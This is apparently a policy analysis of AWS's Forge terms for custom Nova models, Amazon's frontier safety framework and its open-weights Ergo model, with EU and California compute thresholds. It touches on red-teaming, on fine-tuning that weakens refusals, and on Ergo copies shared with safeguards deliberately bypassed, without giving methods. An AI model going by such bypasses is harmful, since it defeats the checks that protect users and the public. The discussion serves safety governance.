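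For custom models deployed on Bedrock, clause 50.12.2 permits similar abuse detection. The December service card described this detection as fully automated too, but ConductAtlas recorded a change on 2 June 2026 to AWS's terms on Bedrock abuse detection and content retention. A builder that chooses Bedrock for its privacy should check what AWS now keeps.

The Customer Agreement adds stronger remedies. AWS can suspend a customer immediately upon notice if it reasonably determines that the customer is in material breach or could expose AWS to liability. The customer still owes any fees incurred during the suspension. If the customer can't fix the problem, or hasn't fixed it after 30 days, AWS can terminate the agreement.

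This system is designed to catch harmful content while a model is in use. It can't show whether a builder tested its model or has a person checking loan refusals, so AWS would have to ask the builder. Clause 60.3.9 covers only deployment and does not provide for checks on the training data.

### A worked case: the publisher

Suppose a publisher runs a site where writers post fiction and readers comment. The publisher trains a custom Nova 2 Lite model to label every post as acceptable or not and give a short reason. Reddit similarly uses Forge for moderation.

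The Acceptable Use Policy bans using AWS to threaten people or promote violence, and a publisher that reads violent text in order to remove it does neither. But the classifiers flag content regardless of its purpose. If the site processes a million posts a month and 2% contain violence that a classifier would flag, the publisher would generate 20,000 flags a month without breaking any rule. AWS may well ask for an explanation, and the publisher can point to its moderation process. It can't solve the problem through the content moderation settings, which don't cover Nova 2 Lite. It's also unclear whether approval for those settings would change how AWS treats the flags.

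The builder must ensure that what it uploads contains no illegal images, which is difficult if the model is meant to find them. The publisher should screen images with a separate tool before they reach the model.

Under the Customer Agreement, the publisher guarantees that it has the necessary rights in its training data, but a licence to publish a novel may not include the right to train AI on it. If a user posts a pirated chapter and the model quotes a paragraph to explain its label, AWS would probably not pay for a resulting claim, because the indemnity excludes claims arising from infringing inputs. Whether the quotation infringes depends on copyright law, not the contract. The publisher could avoid most of the risk by having the model return a label and the position of the offending passage without quoting it.

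AWS's examples of consequential decisions don't include removing a comment. But the list is open-ended, and moderation affects freedom of expression and sometimes a writer's income, so the publisher would be prudent to assume that the duty to test applies. The Customer Agreement also requires the publisher to suspend an end user's access immediately if it learns that the user has caused a violation. Read strictly, this could mean suspending a reader who posts a threat, even if the publisher would rather delete the comment and send a warning.

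After a year, the publisher might want to train its own cheaper classifier on the model's decisions. Clause 50.5 prohibits this if the publisher generates labels for that purpose, but it is unclear whether the publisher may train on its old moderation records.

### What the contract does not require

The May terms and the policies they incorporate do not expressly require Forge builders to follow any of four practices common in discussions of responsible AI. These include red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses, and publishing a model card, a public document on a model's uses, limits and test results.

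| Practice | Required? | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | No | "Testing" for consequential decisions, with no list of what to test |
| Red-teaming | No | The same duty |
| Publishing a model card | No | Advice to consider telling users about the AI |
| Reporting incidents | No | A duty to answer AWS's questions and suspend end users who break the rules |

AWS also does not make safety tests a condition of access. The prerequisites in its September guide cover permissions and computing clusters.

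The Responsible AI Policy could even discourage these practices, because it forbids customers to prompt a model to act in ways that violate AWS's policies and has no exception for red-teaming. AWS is unlikely to enforce this against honest testers, since its own "strong_reject" benchmark sends harmful prompts to the model. But testing a deployed model could set off the classifiers, so the builder should tell AWS about a large test in advance.

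Publishing the results raises a similar problem. The Customer Agreement bans any "public communication" about a customer's use of AWS, which, read literally, would include a model card that names Nova. The service terms do allow customers to publish benchmarks of AWS services if they disclose everything needed to replicate the test. For a safety test, that could mean publishing the harmful prompts. AWS invites customers to refer to its service card in their own documentation, so it evidently accepts some disclosure, but a builder would be wise to get AWS's written consent.

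AWS imposes firmer duties for some other services. Police forces that use its facial recognition service, Rekognition, in criminal investigations must publish a description of how they use it and what safeguards they have. In May 2026 AWS also added governance requirements for Connect Talent, a service for employment decisions, according to ConductAtlas.

### Should AWS leave these practices to builders?

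AWS has good reasons to hold back. The builder knows its users and its data, and a drug-discovery model needs very different tests from a moderation model. Nova 2 Lite is also not an especially dangerous base model. In the service card, AWS reports no sign that it makes information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats easier to get than it already is through internet searches, scientific articles and paid experts. A full set of dangerous-capability tests would be a waste of money for a company that fine-tunes the model to sort customer feedback. To verify the results, AWS would also need more access to private models and data than clause 60.3.8 clearly allows.

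The case against this arrangement is that builders choose the tests while other people bear much of the risk. Someone harmed by a custom model has no rights under the contract between AWS and the builder. Many builders are experts in their own field but not in AI safety, for which AWS has testers and outside specialists. Amazon's tests of Nova 2 Lite also can't measure what a builder adds later. A company that continues training from an early checkpoint on a huge collection of virology papers might give the model abilities that the standard version lacks, and the abuse classifiers would apply only after deployment. Without incident reports, AWS may not learn about a failure in one custom model in time to warn other builders.

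Leaving out the cheap practices is harder to justify than leaving out the expensive ones. A basic refusal test and a duty to report serious incidents would cost little next to a $100,000 subscription, and neither requires AWS to see the builder's data. AWS could reserve dangerous-capability tests for builders whose training data covers fields such as virology or hacking. It already approves each subscription request, and could ask what the training data covers then.

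## Whether Amazon's frontier safety framework covers custom models

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, published in February 2025, describes how the company tests its own models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a chemical weapon. The framework applies to "frontier models developed by Amazon" and mentions customers' fine-tuning only once, as a threat to the safety training of Amazon's models. On the most natural reading, it doesn't cover custom models.

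METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such policies, including Amazon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also gave Amazon feedback on a draft of its framework. Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year. Its October 2025 report to the OECD still linked to the February version, but there may be a newer one, so builders may want to check before relying on the details.

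### What the framework requires

Amazon set a critical capability threshold in each of three areas:

| Area | A model reaches the threshold if it could |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Give expert-level, interactive instruction that enables a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon |
| Offensive hacking | Enable a moderately skilled person to discover new, high-value software vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them |
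| Automated AI research | Replace human researchers and fully automate work on frontier models that pose severe risks |

In the first two areas, the model must also give "material uplift", meaning substantially more help than people can get from public research and tools. Researchers can measure this in a controlled trial:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

If 5% of novices complete a harmless stand-in task using internet search, and 9% complete it when they also have the model, the uplift is 4 percentage points. Amazon doesn't specify how many points count as material.

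Under this definition, the people without Amazon's model may use any public tools, which now include powerful AI models that anyone can download. As those public models improve, the success rate without Amazon's model rises and the measured uplift falls, even though Amazon's model hasn't changed. That's reasonable if the aim is to measure how much one more release adds to the danger, but a model with low measured uplift could still be dangerous.

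Amazon tests its models during training and before deployment. It first tries to find the limits of what a model can do in each area, using automated benchmarks, attacks by expert testers and uplift studies. It then checks whether the safeguards work. Amazon also promises to retest a deployed model before any major update that could meaningfully enhance its abilities.

If a model reaches a threshold, Amazon won't deploy it until safeguards adequately reduce the risk. Some safeguards stop users from drawing out the dangerous ability, and others protect the weights from theft. The testers report the result to the senior vice-president responsible for the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders then approve the safeguards and decide whether to launch. No outside body has a veto, but Amazon commits to publishing information about the evaluation at launch, for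 example in a service card.

### How Amazon has applied it

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports tests of the largest first-generation Nova model in all three areas. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, Amazon also brought in specialist firms to test the model on chemical, biological and nuclear scenarios, and used their findings to improve it. Amazon concluded that Premier was below the CBRN threshold and suitable for public release.

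Premier's result also gives some reassurance about Micro, Lite and Pro, the smaller models of the same generation that builders can customize. But a pass alone doesn't show how far below the threshold a model is, which matters a lot to a builder about to train it further.

Amazon stated in the Nova 2 technical report that it had built in safety measures and guardrails, which is a description of the design rather than a test result. It separately evaluated Nova 2 Lite under the framework, in the same three areas, and promised to publish safety reports on later Nova models as they became generally available. But Amazon offered Forge subscribers early access to Nova 2 Pro and Omni, so they could have started building on a model before its safety report was due.

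The Nova 2 Lite evaluation also contains the nearest thing to a precedent for custom models. Nova Act, Amazon's agent service, runs on a custom version of Nova 2 Lite, and Amazon treated the standard model's results as "indicative" of the custom version. This may well be right for Nova Act, but it would be a poor general rule for Forge, where one builder trains on customer feedback and another might train on virology data.

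### Does the text reach a custom model?

One could argue that the framework covers custom models, because Amazon supplies the checkpoint, the training code, the servers and often much of the data. In a run with 10% customer data, the other 90% comes from Amazon. The framework doesn't define "developed by Amazon", so such a model could count as a joint product.

This reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the framework. The procedure is designed for an Amazon development team, with a senior executive in charge and a launch review at the end, but a custom model's builder develops it and decides when it's ready. Amazon also promises in several places not to release a dangerous model "publicly", whereas a custom model is private to one customer. If the builder put it behind a public app, the builder would be releasing it, not Amazon.

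The promise to retest before major updates has the same problem. If Amazon continued training its own deployed Nova model on a trillion tokens of biology, it would have to test the result, because the training could enhance the model's abilities. But the framework doesn't clearly require anyone to test the result when a builder does the same training in its own account.

In the passage on fine-tuning, Amazon commits to training its models to resist malicious attempts by customers to undo their safety training. This is of limited help with Forge. Customers can weaken refusals by accident, as studies of other models have shown, and an early checkpoint has no safety training to protect. More importantly, the safeguard addresses the model's willingness to help rather than its knowledge, and a chemistry company can teach Nova more chemistry without attacking its safety training.

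The framework's other safeguards have similar limits. Amazon reviews its training data and removes material that could cause unsafe behaviour, but a Forge builder adds its own data afterwards. This may not matter much as long as the base model is well below every threshold. If Amazon put a model above a threshold on Forge, it would have to explain how a checkpoint without safety training could satisfy the framework.

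### Who could test a model that has become more capable?

The contract doesn't require the builder to test a custom model for dangerous capabilities, though the builder is the obvious choice to do so because it has the model and knows the data. Some builders may also lack the expertise. A drug company, for example, may have excellent chemists but no one who knows how to run an uplift study. It could hire specialists to test the model through its AWS endpoint without handing over the weights.

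Amazon has the expertise to test a custom model, but clause 60.3.8 gives it no clear right to do so, and a voluntary safety framework doesn't create one. The simplest solution is for the builder to give Amazon written permission to test the model.

Amazon could also study the risks of customization without examining a customer's model, by training a Forge checkpoint on chemistry, biology or hacking material and measuring how dangerous the result is. In the framework, Amazon already commits to finding the "outer bounds" of its models' abilities, but it doesn't specify whether these include what a customer could add by further training.

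OpenAI has done something close to this. Before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it estimated the worst that someone could do by fine-tuning them. It later fine-tuned them to make gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models for classifying content. Because it added no biology or cybersecurity data in that fine-tuning, OpenAI decided that the earlier estimate still applied.

This rule is better than calling the base model's results "indicative" because it gives a reason that someone can check. A Forge builder could adopt it, but should also review the reward functions, because reinforcement learning can improve a skill without any new documents on the subject. For example, a model rewarded for finding security flaws needs a new hacking test even if its training data contains nothing on hacking.

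Applying the rule also requires knowing what data Amazon put into the mix. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, part of the December 2025 edition of Stanford's index of AI developers' openness, scored Amazon 0 on disclosing its main sources of licensed data. Amazon had named the *New York Times* but had not made clear whether it was the only source, so a builder has to take the rest of Amazon's data largely on trust.

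In September 2026, Amazon called for "rigorous testing" and safeguards for AI (Reuters, *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards*, 2026). Two months later, AWS chief executive Matt Garman argued that safety can't rely on an "emergency brake" and that companies should get the foundation right (Moore, *'Get the foundation right'*, 2026). Forge falls short of that standard because the main controls AWS has over a custom model are the kind of brake Garman described: abuse classifiers that run after deployment and the power to suspend access.

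### How large is the risk?

For most builders, the risk is probably very small, because Nova 2 Lite is not especially dangerous and training it on a company's house style will not make it so. The price and approval process also make Forge a strange choice for someone planning a crime, who could download a stronger model for free and train it without AWS watching.

The last point is the strongest, but it works better against malicious builders than careless ones. A legitimate company can make a dangerous model without meaning to, then leave it open to a rogue employee or someone who steals a password.

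Drug developers, for example, need to predict whether a molecule is toxic so that they can avoid it, and a model that does this well could also help someone looking for toxic molecules. Nothing suggests that Nimbus Therapeutics' custom Nova model is dangerous, but the company's reported results show that specialist training can make a modest model outperform stronger ones in a narrow field. Tests of the standard model can't rule out that such training would improve a harmful skill in the same way.

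Even a full test under the framework could miss this kind of model, because Amazon's CBRN threshold concerns a model's ability to instruct non-experts. A model that saves a trained chemist six months of work but is no help to a novice would stay below the threshold. A model that scores molecules but can't explain anything might also stay below it. The abuse classifiers may not help much either, since a harmful molecule written in chemical notation doesn't look like a threat or a bomb recipe.

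If AWS required dangerous-capability tests from builders in sensitive fields, those tests would need to measure how much the model helps both experts and novices.

### Amazon Ergo and the loss of hosting controls

On 1 December 2026 Amazon gave builders a very different option, Ergo, which it describes as a "frontier open-weights model" for software engineering and agents. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each token. Peter DeSantis, who is in charge of Amazon's foundation models, said it was not quite as good as the latest closed models but better than the best from a few months earlier (Gillin, 2026, *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*).

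The framework clearly covers Ergo, since Amazon developed the model and calls it a frontier model. Amazon should therefore have tested it against all three thresholds before release and should publish information about the results. The benchmark table in Ergo's launch post measures coding, science and office work, so it can't replace those results. It does include FrontierML, a machine-learning benchmark on which Ergo scored 24.5 against 57.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which suggests that Ergo is unlikely to replace whole AI research teams. Hacking is the first area to check, because a model that is good at understanding and changing large programs may also be good at finding their weak points. A builder should ask Amazon for the hacking result before training Ergo further.

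Ergo's licence allows people to run, change, redistribute and sell the model, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026). They must include the licence with every copy and follow an acceptable use policy. A company that offers Ergo to others as a hosted model needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million in twelve months. The licence has no rule on using Ergo's output to train other models, which the Forge terms restrict.

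Some of Ergo's safety rules resemble those for Forge. Users who apply Ergo to credit, medical, employment or legal decisions must test it, provide human oversight and inform the people who use their product. They may not deliberately bypass the model's safeguards. Amazon says it did not design or test Ergo for uses that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants.

The difference is in what Amazon can do when someone ignores the rules:

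| Control | Custom Nova model on AWS | Downloaded copy of Ergo |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Stay on Amazon's servers | Anyone can copy and change them |
| Moderation of answers | On by default, and Amazon must approve changes | Whoever runs the model decides |
| Abuse detection | AWS may scan inputs and outputs | AWS sees neither |
| Response to misuse | AWS can suspend access | Amazon can try to enforce the licence |
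| Response to a newly found flaw | Amazon can update its moderation and classifiers | Old copies stay in circulation |

By 2 December, one day after the release, KIberblick found that people were sharing versions of Ergo on the model-hosting site Hugging Face with the safeguards deliberately bypassed. Using these versions breaches the licence, but Amazon can't switch them off.

Size is the main practical obstacle to misuse. The smallest official version is 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight data-centre GPUs, depending on the GPU type. Most people's computers can't run it, but anyone who can rent a server still could.

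*AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reported that AWS told customers who download, fine-tune or host Ergo themselves that they must evaluate and safeguard their own deployments. The framework's tests therefore matter more for Ergo than for Nova, because they are the last check that Amazon fully controls.

### When the law treats the builder as the developer

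In the EU, a company that changes a general-purpose AI model can become the legal provider of the new version. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 put the line at a third of the computing power used to train the original. A common rule of thumb for that quantity is

training compute ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens

A builder that updates all of Nova's weights trains the same number of weights as Amazon did, so the ratio of their training compute depends only on the number of tokens each used. If Amazon trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, a builder would become the provider at about 5 trillion. A builder that mixed 1 trillion of its own tokens with an equal amount of Amazon's data would train on 2 trillion, well below that threshold.

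The result changes if the builder doesn't know how much compute Amazon used and can't estimate it. For a model without "systemic risk", the EU's term for the most capable models, the guidelines then set a fixed limit of a third of 10²³ operations. A builder training a model that uses 20 billion weights per token would reach this limit at about 280 billion tokens. That is within the range AWS suggests for mid-training, so a builder planning a large run for the European market has reason to ask Amazon how much compute it used.

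A builder that becomes a provider mostly has to produce paperwork about its own changes, such as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Amazon has published such a summary for standard Nova 2 Lite and last updated it on 27 July 2026, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026). The EU requires severe-risk evaluations only for models with systemic risk, which it presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A builder could therefore train a specialist chemistry model, become its legal provider and still have no duty under these rules to test whether it helps people make weapons.

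California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is even less likely to apply to a Forge builder. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training and later fine-tuning. By the rule of thumb above, even Ergo would need about 300 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. Developers above it must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

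Both laws use computing power as a proxy for danger, which works badly for specialist models. Training on a few billion well-chosen tokens could add a harmful skill with a tiny fraction of the compute needed to reach either law's threshold.
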